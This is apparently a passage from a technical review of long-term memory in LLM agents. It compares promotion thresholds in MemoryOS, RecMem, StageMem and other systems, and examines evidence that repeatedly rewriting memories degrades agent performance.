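A record of one session can affect later ones, as in *The Memory Trap*, and it has more chances to do so once software rewrites it as a lasting statement about the user. Many memory systems set a transfer threshold for this step, a value that a record or group of records must reach before moving into a longer-lasting store. In Smallville, an agent reflected when its importance ratings added up to 150. Several newer systems count pages, retrievals or repetitions instead.

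### Heat in MemoryOS

Kang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Memory OS of AI Agent*, describe the three levels of storage in MemoryOS. The short-term store is a queue of seven pages. Each page holds one message from the user, the agent's reply and the time, and all seven go into every prompt. When the queue is full, the software moves the oldest page to the mid-term store, where pages on the same topic form a segment. A page joins a segment if

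cos(page, segment) + shared keywords / distinct keywords > 0.6

A language model chooses the keywords. If the page and the segment have five distinct keywords between them and share two, the keywords contribute 0.4, and a cosine similarity of just over 0.2 is enough.

The long-term store contains a profile of the user, with traits along 90 dimensions such as needs and interests, and a list of up to 100 facts about the user. It has a similar list for the agent. A segment contributes to this store when its heat exceeds 5:

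heat = retrievals + pages + exp(−t / μ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the segment, and μ is 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The formula allows a different weight for each term, but Kang and colleagues set all three to 1. Some invented segments show the effect:

| Segment | Retrievals | Pages | Recency | Heat | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pages, new | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 6.00 | Yes |
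| Five pages, untouched for a year | 0 | 5 | 0.04 | 5.04 | Yes |
| Four pages, new | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 5.00 | No |
| Four pages, retrieved once, a month ago | 1 | 4 | 0.77 | 5.77 | Yes |
| One page, just retrieved for the fourth time | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.00 | Yes |

With such a long time constant, recency falls by only 0.01 in a day, but a shorter one would not affect promotion. Retrievals and pages are whole numbers, and recency is always above 0 and at most 1, so heat exceeds 5 exactly when retrievals and pages add up to at least 5. The system's official documentation, BAI-LAB's *MemoryOS*, describes much the same rule, basing heat on visits and length of interaction without mentioning recency.

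Recency has slightly more influence on deletion. When the mid-term store exceeds 200 segments, the software deletes the one with the lowest heat, and recency decides between segments with equal counts. A segment with a single remark about an allergy has a heat of at most 2 until the agent retrieves it, so it is among the first to be deleted.

As in MemoryBank, a retrieval counts whether or not it helped. For each question, the software selects the five best-matching segments and updates their retrieval counts. If it does this exactly as the paper describes, every question raises the heat of every segment while the store holds five or fewer. A one-page segment would then pass the threshold after four questions on any topic.

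### After the transfer

A promoted segment stays in the mid-term store. A language model extracts traits and facts from its pages, and the software resets its page count to zero. The score of a five-page segment that the agent has never retrieved therefore drops from 6 to 1. Kang and colleagues don't mention resetting the retrieval count. Without that reset, a segment with five retrievals would stay above the threshold permanently, and the software might promote it repeatedly.

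According to a review of the program's code, also titled *MemoryOS*, the program analyses only the pages in a hot segment that it has not analysed before, so it does not keep extracting the same remarks. The review does not establish whether the retrieval count resets. If the count does not reset, the threshold stops filtering that segment's pages, and each new page can change the profile soon after it joins.

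The code review also found that entries in the long-term store have no confidence value and aren't required to link to the pages they came from. Once the store's list of facts is full, each new fact replaces the oldest, even if the oldest records something as important as an allergy.

### What the MemoryOS results cover

On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, MemoryOS reached an average F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) of 36.23. That is 24% higher than the 29.13 scored by the best competitor, MemGPT, an earlier system in which the model itself moves text between the prompt and outside storage. The headline gain is larger, at 49.11%, or 48.36% in the version that Kang and colleagues published at a conference. It is the average of the percentage gains in four categories of question, and questions about time raise it because their scores more than doubled from a low base (9.15 to 20.02). On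 GVD, a set of simulated ten-day conversations, MemoryOS retrieved the right memory for 93.3% of questions, compared with 90.4% for A-Mem.

In the ablations, removing the mid-term store reduced performance the most, followed by removing the long-term store. Since the mid-term store holds the original pages, this is better evidence for keeping raw records available than for any rule about promoting them. Kang and colleagues varied the number of retrieved pages from 5 to 40 but never the heat threshold, so their results give no reason to prefer a threshold of 5 to 3 or 10. BAI-LAB uses 5 as the default, but one example in its documentation uses 13 and reports no results.

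### Waiting for a topic to recur

MemoryOS calls a language model for every page it files, and Mem0 and A-Mem also process every exchange. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) delays this work until a topic has come up several times, an idea it takes partly from Atkinson and Shiffrin's account of rehearsal.

RecMem embeds each new exchange and saves it unedited in a raw store, which requires no call to a language model. It then compares the exchange with the summaries it has already written. If the closest summary has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the exchange, a model merges the exchange into it. Otherwise, the software looks for similar exchanges in the raw store:

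similar = stored exchanges whose cosine with the new one is at least 0.7

consolidate if the number of similar exchanges is at least 5

When the count is high enough, a model sorts the whole group by date and summarizes it. It then rereads the exchanges and saves any lasting facts the summary left out. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks twice about ordering a birthday cake. The summary records that the cake is for the user's sister, Mia, and the second reading adds that she is allergic to peanuts.

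The paper is ambiguous about whether the new exchange counts towards the five. The formula adds it to the group only after the count, so consolidation would take six exchanges. In the cake example, though, the threshold is 2 and consolidation begins at the second mention. Dai and colleagues recommend a cosine of 0.7 and a count of 5 for casual conversation, and 0.6 and 4 for longer conversations about tasks.

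The two systems treat the same history differently:

| What happens | MemoryOS | RecMem |
|---|---|---|
| Six similar exchanges in one afternoon | Promotes them once five have left the queue | Consolidates them |
| Six similar exchanges over a year | Promotes them if they join one segment | Consolidates them |
| One remark, retrieved four times | Promotes it | Leaves it raw |
| One remark on a topic that already has a summary | Adds it to the segment, where it waits for enough heat | Merges it at once |

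RecMem ignores retrievals, so appearing in search results isn't enough to move a memory into long-term storage. However, the count threshold applies only to new topics, so a single passing remark can change the summary of a topic that already has one.

### What waiting saves

Dai and colleagues compared the systems using GPT-4.1-mini. The token figures are averages per conversation and include all input and output tokens used to build the memory.

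| System | LoCoMo (% correct) | Tokens to build, LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S (% correct) | Tokens to build, LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.18 | 0 | 66.20 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 62.92 | 1,521,000 | 71.20 | 1,627,000 |
| A-Mem | 68.83 | 1,460,000 | 71.60 | 1,264,000 |
| MemoryOS | 67.60 | 401,000 | 74.40 | 669,000 |
| RecMem | 81.10 | 193,000 | 76.80 | 365,000 |

RecMem's largest saving was 87%, compared with Mem0 on LoCoMo. Compared with MemoryOS, it saved 52% on LoCoMo and 45% on LongMemEval-S. Whether a memory is worth building also depends on how many questions it will be used to answer. On LoCoMo, each question used about 31,500 tokens with the full history and 2,750 with RecMem, so after seven questions RecMem had made up for the tokens used to build its memory. Mem0 took 52 questions. The full history was the most accurate option on LoCoMo, where conversations are short.

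Raising the count threshold from 5 to 6 lowered accuracy on LoCoMo from 81.1% to 78.9%, while token use fell only gradually. Dai and colleagues suggest that, with the higher threshold, some recurring topics still have no summary or extracted facts when the question comes. They also suggest that the model is more likely to omit something because it has more exchanges to summarise at once when consolidation begins. They did not test the two explanations separately.

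The drop is about 34 of 1,540 questions, all drawn from ten conversations, so its exact size is uncertain. Dai and colleagues also identified 5 as the best setting on the same benchmark they used for their main result, which probably inflates the 81.1% slightly. Even with a count threshold of 6, RecMem was ten points ahead of A-Mem. Performance also peaked at a similarity threshold of 0.7. Lower values grouped unrelated exchanges, and higher ones split a single topic into groups too small to reach the count threshold.

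The ablations show that much useful information never meets the transfer rule. Removing the raw store reduced accuracy from 81.10% to 51.88%, because exchanges that had not recurred were stored nowhere else. Removing the extracted facts reduced it to 70.58%, and removing the summaries only to 79.94%. No version removed both the facts and the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how well RecMem would have done without consolidation.

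Dai and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is an imperfect sign of importance. A user may give a safety instruction only once, for example. RecMem keeps that instruction in the raw store, where a search can still find it, but doesn't give the agent a summary linking it to related events.

### Separating belief from importance

A count of repetitions doesn't separate how likely a memory is to be true from how much it is worth keeping. An assistant can have strong evidence that its user parked on level 3 this morning but no reason to remember it next week. *StageMem* (Han, 2026) therefore gives each memory separate values for confidence, which is how likely the system rates the content to be true, and strength.

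StageMem has three stages (transient, working and durable) and reviews a stage only when it fills up. A memory then moves one stage deeper if both its confidence and its strength reach the thresholds for that stage. Supporting evidence raises confidence and contradictions lower it, while use and repetition raise strength. These changes are smaller in deeper stages. Other things being equal, a contradiction lowers confidence in a durable memory only a tenth as much as in a transient one, which protects established memories against a single odd remark. When the system accepts a correction, however, it replaces the old value outright.

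Han tested the rule on artificial streams in which many items look worth keeping and only later does one prove important.

| Version | Recall of the important item | Share of capacity used | Share of stored items in deeper stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| StageMem | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Confidence threshold only | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Confidence and strength combined in one value | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
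| Single stage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Imitation of Mem0 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Removing the strength threshold raised the share of stored items in the deeper stages from 25% to 89%, and most of those items were unimportant. A system that promotes every item it rates as true will therefore fill its long-term storage with trivial facts. The imitation of Mem0 failed because it selected what to keep at the outset and stored too little.

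The test gives weaker support for keeping two separate values. The version that combined them recalled the important item just as reliably, used less space and promoted nothing. In StageMem itself, all items in the deeper stages apparently made up 0.25 of the store, and so did the unimportant items there, which suggests that everything it had promoted by the end was unimportant. The important item seems to have survived in the transient stage. So the test supports letting items into a short-term store before judging them, but it provides little evidence that the promotion rule picks the right ones. The streams also follow a fixed pattern, and Han got identical results with 128, 256 and 512 samples.

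### Setting thresholds on invented conversations

*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft design that promotes a fixed share of events to long-term storage. Every six hours, by default, the software scores new events for importance. It promotes the top 20%, leaves the middle 60% in a shorter-lived store and marks the bottom 20% for removal. This quota works whatever scale the scores are on, but it promotes a fifth of the events even when none of them are important.

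Kerestecioglu and colleagues set their thresholds on conversations written by a language model, because tuning a threshold on the same benchmark used to report results tends to overstate how well it works. They embedded 88 messages from eight conversations, compared every pair and set the threshold for near-duplicates at the 99th percentile of similarity, 0.559. Similar percentile rules gave 0.404 as the maximum distance between messages in a cluster and 0.542 as the similarity at which memories count as interfering.

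These rules can adapt to a new embedding model, which a fixed cosine threshold of 0.7 can't do. But they build in an assumption about how common duplicates are. The 88 messages form 3,828 pairs, so the 99th percentile marks about 38 of them as near-duplicates even if nobody repeated anything.

The researchers set the weights in the importance score using 483 messages that the generator had labelled in advance as substance or filler, giving the most weight to the signals that best separated the two. Message length received a weight of 0.363 and position in the conversation 0.325, while recency fell from 0.25 in the original design to 0.019. These weights can still be biased, even though the researchers didn't use the benchmark to set them. For example, a score that favours long messages may rank "I'm allergic to peanuts" below a long anecdote about a delayed train.

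The researchers then ran the system on 120,000 events from the issue tracker of the code editor VSCode. They measured retention precision, which reflects whether later activity referred to the events the system kept. Precision rose from 75.4% with everything kept to 97.2%, and the store shrank by 58%. Precision doesn't show how many useful events the system removed. If 75.4% of all events were useful and 97.2% of the remaining 42% were, the system kept only about 54% of the useful events. Some of the removed events were presumably duplicates of others it kept, so the loss of information may be smaller.

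On LongMemEval-S, removing near-duplicates left accuracy at 76.8%, against 78.4% for ordinary retrieval, a difference well within the margin of error. Correct answers to questions about preferences rose from 17 to 21 out of 30, but that is too few questions to establish a benefit. Merging clusters into summaries cut overall accuracy to 48.4%, a loss caused by rewriting the memories, not by the choice of which to promote. On the longer version of the benchmark, accuracy was 70.1% when the store could hold 200,000 tokens, close to the 71.2% for ordinary retrieval, but 38.8% when it could hold only 25,000. None of these comparisons varied the 20% quota.

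The design also includes a waiting period after promotion. A new summary starts with an activation of about 0.03 and reaches 0.5, the level needed for retrieval, after a week:

activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−(hours − 168) / 48))

The original event stays available in the meantime. Kerestecioglu and colleagues set activation to 1 in all their experiments, so they did not test the waiting period. The formula depends only on time, so a mistaken summary would become active after a week just as a correct one would.

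### Passing remarks and stale profiles

Lowering the transfer threshold risks recording a passing remark as a lasting trait, and raising it risks leaving the profile out of date. Suppose a user asks the office assistant five questions about vegan restaurants because a client is visiting. In MemoryOS, these can form a five-page segment, and the model may record that the user likes vegan food. MemoryOS includes every trait in the profile in every prompt, relevant or not, so the assistant may keep suggesting vegan restaurants long after the client has left.

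A month later, the user mentions having moved to Lisbon. That remark starts a new segment with a heat of 2, and the profile keeps the old city until the segment gains four more pages or retrievals. With a threshold of 13, the vegan restaurants would not have reached the profile so soon, but the move to Lisbon would need 12 more pages or retrievals instead of four. No single heat threshold works for both cases, because the temporary interest produced more pages than the permanent change. Counting separate days instead of pages would help with the restaurants but not with Lisbon, which needs a rule that recognises an explicit change of fact.

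This example is an inference from the formula. Nobody has published a test that varies MemoryOS's threshold and counts the false or outdated traits in the resulting profiles. MemoryOS made both kinds of error in Ding and Wu's comparison, but that test can't show how many the threshold caused.

Han measured the trade-off most directly, by training a small network to set each memory's initial strength. Changing the training objective reduced wrongful promotions of one-off filler from 145 to 128, but increased early discards of moderately supported items from 58 to 64. Even after the change, only 40% of promotions were correct. The items were artificial, though, and the change affected initial strengths but not the thresholds.

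The remaining evidence comes from questions about past conversations. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, MemoryOS answered all 30 LongMemEval-S questions about preferences correctly with GPT-4.1-mini, and RecMem answered 26. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 21 and 14. A standing profile may well help with preferences, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the transfer rule. On questions about facts that had changed, RecMem scored higher with GPT-4o-mini (80.8% to 73.1%) and MemoryOS scored higher with GPT-4.1-mini (80.8% to 75.6%), so neither rule was clearly better at keeping memories up to date.

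None of these experiments measured drift, which would require tracking an agent's behaviour as its profile changed. An agent can answer every question about the restaurant conversation correctly and still wrongly treat its user as a vegan. A suitable test would give agents the same histories but different thresholds, then set tasks where a false trait or an outdated city would change the outcome.

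Until such results exist, the two errors can be compared by how easily an agent can recover from them. If the system promotes a memory too late, the original exchange can still reach the prompt, provided the software keeps and searches it, as RecMem does with its raw store. If the system promotes a memory too early, the false trait can affect every answer, and if the entry has no link to its source, the user or the software has little basis for withdrawing it. This favours a fairly high threshold for traits that go into every prompt, a searchable store of raw exchanges, and a date and source for every trait.

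## What repeated rewriting does to memory

Many systems keep rewriting a memory after it enters long-term storage. RecMem (Dai et al.), for instance, uses a model to merge each new exchange on a familiar topic into the existing summary, so a detail has to survive every merge. If each rewrite had a 98% chance of keeping a given detail, about 36% of the details would survive 50 rewrites, compared with 98% in a fresh summary of the original records.

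In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such losses harm agents that learn from past tasks. For their main tests, they built memories from successful attempts or correct solutions, so errors in the original experience could not explain poor results.

### One pass or a stream

The researchers compared two ways of turning the same records into lessons. In one-pass consolidation, a model reads all the records and writes the lessons once. In streamed consolidation, it reads the records in small batches and updates the lessons after each batch, as an agent would have to do while working. All the lessons go into the prompt at test time, which rules out retrieval failures.

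The main test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles with coloured shapes on a grid. The agent sees pairs of grids, before and after a change, and writes a program that makes the same change. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for choosing shapes (such as the largest shape, or those inside a frame) with one of seven changes (such as recolouring them or hollowing them out). The correct grouping of the puzzles is therefore known and can be compared with the model's.

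The agent's memory has a buffer for episodes, which here are puzzles with their solutions, and a store for lessons. The model manages both with three actions. *Retain* keeps an episode unchanged, *delete* removes an entry, and *consolidate* turns episodes into lessons. In the forced mode, the model must consolidate in every round and can't carry any episodes over to the next. In the automatic mode, it chooses among the three actions. A third mode allows only retaining and deleting.

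### Failing on problems it had solved

GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles without memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly with the correct solutions, updating its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19, or 53%. (Zhang and colleagues also give this figure as 54%, and mistakenly call it the failure rate in their abstract.) With lessons consolidated in a single pass, it still solved at least 18.

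Ten repeats of the experiment produced a smaller contrast, with 70.0% for one-pass consolidation and 55.8% for streaming. Part of the fall from 100% may come from choosing puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved, since a model that solves a puzzle once won't always solve it again. A wider set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline because it includes every puzzle that GPT-5.4 solved in at least five of ten runs without memory.

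| Memory | Average success (%) | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| Streamed, after one round | 55.1 | 22 |
| Streamed, after ten rounds | 38.5 | 20 |

After one round, average success had hardly changed, but the agent now failed 11 of the puzzles in every run. A faulty lesson made it repeat the same failure, whereas without memory its failures were spread across the puzzles, so another attempt would often succeed.

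Zhang and colleagues also tested whether long prompts or poor instructions explained the drop in accuracy. Prompt length did not explain it, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. Better instructions helped only partly. An automatic prompt optimiser raised accuracy with the damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3% by telling the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them when they conflicted with the examples.

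Similar declines appeared in other tasks. In the simulated shop WebShop, an agent used Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which turns records into reusable procedures. The agent scored 0.64 when its memory was built from eight examples, but only 0.20 when it was built from 128, the same as without memory. In the simulated household ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano rewrote them over 200 rounds. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 without memory. A stronger model might have done less damage when rewriting the lessons.

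The researchers tested whether more capable models avoid the problem by running four of them as coding agents that could inspect, revise and delete their own memories. The table shows their accuracy on 50 ARC-AGI Stream puzzles.

| Model | No memory (%) | Best result with memory (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
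| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved and then got worse, though chance could produce some of this pattern. The middle column gives the highest of several results, so the last result cannot exceed it. GPT-5.5's fall from 80% to 68% is a difference of only six puzzles, but chance is less likely to explain the 22-point falls for GLM and DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory, so memory can still help after it has declined.

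### How lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of mistake. The first is grouping experiences that don't belong together. In one run on the 19 puzzles, the memory shrank to a single lesson, which was to treat the largest shape as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside. GPT-5.4 was then given a new puzzle that only required erasing every shape of one colour. It followed the lesson, produced an empty grid and failed all ten test cases, though it passed all ten without memory.

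When the model was free to manage its episodes, it could tell the puzzle types apart, but it kept examples of all six only after seeing 568 puzzles. In the forced mode, it had to write lessons long before that, and it often merged different types.

The second mistake is dropping the conditions under which a lesson applies. Some ALFWorld tasks ask the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp. After 200 rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-nano, 21 of the 38 lessons were instructions to light the target with the lamp whatever the task, although only eight of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The rewriting had also removed useful facts, such as that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

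A WebShop lesson had a similar fault. The instruction was to keep turning pages until "a suitable item appears", with no description of a suitable item. When the researchers removed this lesson and left the other seven unchanged, GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and GPT-5-mini's from 18 to 23. Both models also turned less than half as many pages. Each condition ran only once, but the change in behaviour is direct evidence that the lesson caused problems.

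The third mistake is overfitting, which means learning details of the examples instead of the method they share. When the researchers repeatedly used puzzles of a single type, the agent kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations. An example of an overly narrow rule, from a different run on ALFWorld, was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, although tasks of that type also use countertops, shelves and other destinations.

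Rewriting a memory can also make its importance score unreliable. In ExpeL, a system that gives votes to useful rules, one rule started as specific advice about examining one object with another, and had 28 votes. After 200 rounds, it only recommended actions that "directly advance the current subgoal", but it had 99 votes. ExpeL had kept the old votes each time it replaced the text, so the total no longer measured the value of the current advice.

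Repeated rewriting can also distort facts about people. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored facts through repeated consolidation and found growing errors in when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or complete. In one example, a model turned a woman's plan to build an academy into a statement that she was already building it. On questions that needed the affected fact, a distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, almost as much as having no memory of the fact (93 to 99.5 points).

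Rewriting a summary can lose a fact just because of its position. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), GPT-6 Luna kept rewriting a summary that included a user's favourite skincare brand. As the text grew, the brand moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and the software cut off the end, including the brand.

### Which part of the update does the damage

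To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and do at each update. They used ARC-AGI Stream, with one puzzle per update, and reported results after 400 puzzles. Accuracy without memory was 38.6%.

| What the model does at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Adds lessons, with the existing ones in view | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, with the existing ones in view | 64.0 |
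| Adds lessons, with the existing ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keeps the solved puzzles and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

These figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Banning in-place rewriting added 6.8 points, which is a fifth of the gap between the first and last rows and no more than the standard deviation of the ten runs behind the 43.2%. Hiding the existing lessons added another 20 points, which suggests that early mistakes mislead the model when it writes later lessons. Even with the lessons hidden, accuracy stayed below 76.6%, so the model loses some information the first time it writes a lesson.

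Hiding old lessons from the model is impractical. With eight puzzles per update, it lowered accuracy at both checkpoints with results. The model also couldn't avoid duplicates, so it wrote nearly five times as many entries, which eventually exceeded the maximum prompt length. Letting the model delete lessons but not edit them is more practical and raised accuracy from 50% to 64%.

### Keeping the episodes

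If rewriting loses information, an agent may do better with the original records. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld by comparing separate records of past tasks with three systems that build shared lessons. ACE maintains a list of short rules, AWM writes procedures, and Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites one document after every task. The figures are averages of four repeats.

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini, success (%) | GPT-5-mini, success (%) |
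|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Separate records | 91.1 | 81.9 |
| ACE | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| AWM | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1 | 48.2 |

Separate records did not always work better. On AppWorld's simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE and at most 70% with any selection of records.

A model had already condensed each record in these comparisons, and the ALFWorld records also included some general guidance. But the model had processed each record only once and separately from the others. The results are therefore evidence against merging records and repeatedly rewriting the merged text, and weaker evidence about summarising a single episode. The puzzle experiment, by contrast, used unaltered solutions, and these gave the best result in the table.

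When GPT-5.4 could manage its own memory, it filled the episode buffer and wrote few lessons. The episodes alone provided nearly all the benefit of its full memory, while the lessons alone were no better than no memory.

### Rules that return after deletion

Agents can still repeat mistakes from stored records, because they copy the methods in them. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe a further danger, which they call error reproduction, when an agent also writes rules from its records. A faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, the software records those actions, and a model later derives the same rule from the records.

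Suppose the health-records agent writes the rule "To count patients, count their prescriptions" and follows it in its code for several drugs. Someone then notices the mistake and deletes the rule, but the code stays in the store. When a model next searches the store for useful patterns, it may find that the agent usually counts prescriptions and write the rule again.

Their alternative is Anti-Persistence, the design behind their agent that turns records of past tasks into temporary advice, such as a plan. The agent deletes this advice after each task and keeps the new record and its outcome. To choose between reading up to five records directly and using one of the three kinds of advice, it looks up as many as ten similar past tasks:

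value of an option = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of past tasks the agent looked up, and n is how many of them used the option. The average reward gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. Success earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 if the option needed an extra model call. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, four used the records directly, with an average reward of 0.75, and two used a plan, with an average of 0.65. The values are 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13 for the records and 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19 for a plan, so the agent tries a plan, which it has used less often.

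Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. After ten rounds of learning, average success across the nine combinations of model and benchmark was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored records, 49.0% with stored rules and 49.3% with both records and rules. Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine. In the other two, both with Gemma-4-31B, Reflexion, which stores the agent's comments on its own attempts, scored 98.0% on ALFWorld compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence, and storing both records and rules scored 56.3% on ScienceWorld compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

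A more direct comparison keeps the rest of the design the same and changes only whether the advice survives the task.

| Model and test | Advice discarded (%) | Advice stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the advice helped every time, especially with the weaker Llama model. Anti-Persistence also used slightly fewer model calls per task on average than storing records alone (9.3 versus 9.5), because good advice can shorten a task.

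However, the advantage over stored records may depend on careful tuning. On WebShop, Qwen scored 54.0% with the default settings and 50.7% with stored records alone. Wang and colleagues also tested eight other settings of the recency factor and the numbers of records and outcomes retrieved on WebShop, and all eight scored 50.0% or less. They compared the settings on the same tasks they used for their main results, so the 54.0% could partly reflect a lucky choice of settings.

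### How strong the evidence for the cycle is

The results above show that stored advice can hurt performance, but they don't show that errors pass through records into new rules. A stored rule could cause all the harm just by being put back into the prompt. To look for errors passing from old rules to new ones, Wang and colleagues marked a rule as suspect if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. They then traced which rules had been in the prompt when the agent produced the records used to write each new rule.

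In most of the six settings that Wang and colleagues examined, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld. But hard tasks could explain this even if rules inherit no errors, since a rule that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will look harmful, and so will later rules about the same tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report how many rules each group contained, and they say they have not checked the totals against the detailed logs. They present the finding as an association.

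Another experiment confirms only the first step, from rule to action. GPT-5.5 wrote correct and incorrect versions of rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen succeeded on 40% of the tasks with the correct rules, 20% with the incorrect ones and 23% with no rules. The experiment ended before new rules were derived from the resulting records. Error reproduction is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is weak. A convincing test of the cycle would plant a faulty rule, let the agent act on it, delete the rule, and check whether it returned more often than in a matching run that never contained it.

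### Why agents still need some abstraction

Records grow for as long as the agent works. When Zhang and colleagues padded a prompt with 1,200 solved puzzles, the text came to about 733,000 tokens. Retrieval can select a few records, but those may not reveal a pattern that spans hundreds. An agent that follows Anti-Persistence also has to work out good advice again each time, even when a reliable rule would have stayed useful for years, a drawback that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

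Raw records also transfer poorly to different work, as with agents that learned one household task and then switched to another. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer across six coding benchmarks by giving agents on each only memories from the other five. With GPT-5-mini, average success within three attempts was 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with raw command logs, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with general insights. Raw logs lowered success on two benchmarks. The insights mostly helped with working habits, such as inspecting the code first and checking the result, rather than with particular solutions.

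Insights scored only 2.6 points higher than raw logs, and part of that advantage came from a benchmark where one extra success changes the score by about eight points. The result is compatible with the decline that Zhang and colleagues found, because Kim and colleagues wrote each insight once, from a single task, and never merged or rewrote it. Abstraction can therefore help an agent without repeated rewriting.

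Repeated consolidation may also work when it preserves established knowledge. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a lesson about a desk lamp in ALFWorld. The lesson gained support from tasks with different objects, while details of an ordinary task faded. This example was selected from a single run, so it can't show how often such lessons survive.

### When to consolidate, and from what

Two ways to reduce the damage are to consolidate less often and to let the model choose when to do it. Zhang and colleagues tried both with GPT-5.4 on 400 puzzles, repeating each condition ten times.

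| Puzzles per update | Model must consolidate (%) | Model chooses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| 8 | 47.8 | 39.8 |
| 32 | 59.0 | 55.4 |

Waiting for 32 puzzles was clearly better than updating after each one, probably because the model could see more examples of each type before deciding what they had in common, but accuracy was still far below the 76.6% from the solved puzzles. Letting the model choose helped only with single-puzzle updates. The paper's abstract reports that agents with a choice doubled the accuracy of those without one, but these averages show no such advantage. A model's own judgement therefore seems a less reliable way to control updates than a rule that makes it wait for more evidence, as RecMem's does. Grouping similar tasks before consolidation produced better lessons than mixing them.

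The text a model reads may matter more than when it writes. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. A single agent played eight rounds in a world and kept its whole history. In a chain, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Liu showed that 300 characters were enough for all of a world's rules by writing such a note for every world. Yet with all six models, the chain learned only about as much in eight rounds as the single agent did in four.

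Liu then kept the 300-character limit but let each writer read the complete record of earlier rounds. On the worlds with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the difference. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, for example, included 47% of a world's rules, up from 24%. Most of the loss had come from summarising summaries. Asking writers to list their evidence or revise the old note carefully hardly reduced the loss, because a writer who has seen only one round and a predecessor's guesses can't record a rule that becomes visible only across several rounds.

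The results suggest that rebuilding a summary from its records works better than editing the previous version, but rebuilding requires more reading. A model that reread every record after each of 400 tasks would read 80,200 records in total. Rebuilding after every 32 tasks would reduce that to 2,496, compared with 400 for ordinary streaming, in which the model reads each record once.

Links between lessons and records can further reduce the work of rebuilding lessons. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that consolidation preserve links to the supporting evidence instead of replacing it. A model can then rebuild a lesson drawn from 12 episodes using only those 12, however large the store becomes. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) describes a way to use detailed episodes for tasks that closely resemble past ones and general lessons for those that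 don't. Neither measure corrects bad grouping, though. If the model has linked puzzles about frames to a lesson about colours, rebuilding that lesson from its sources will repeat the mistake.
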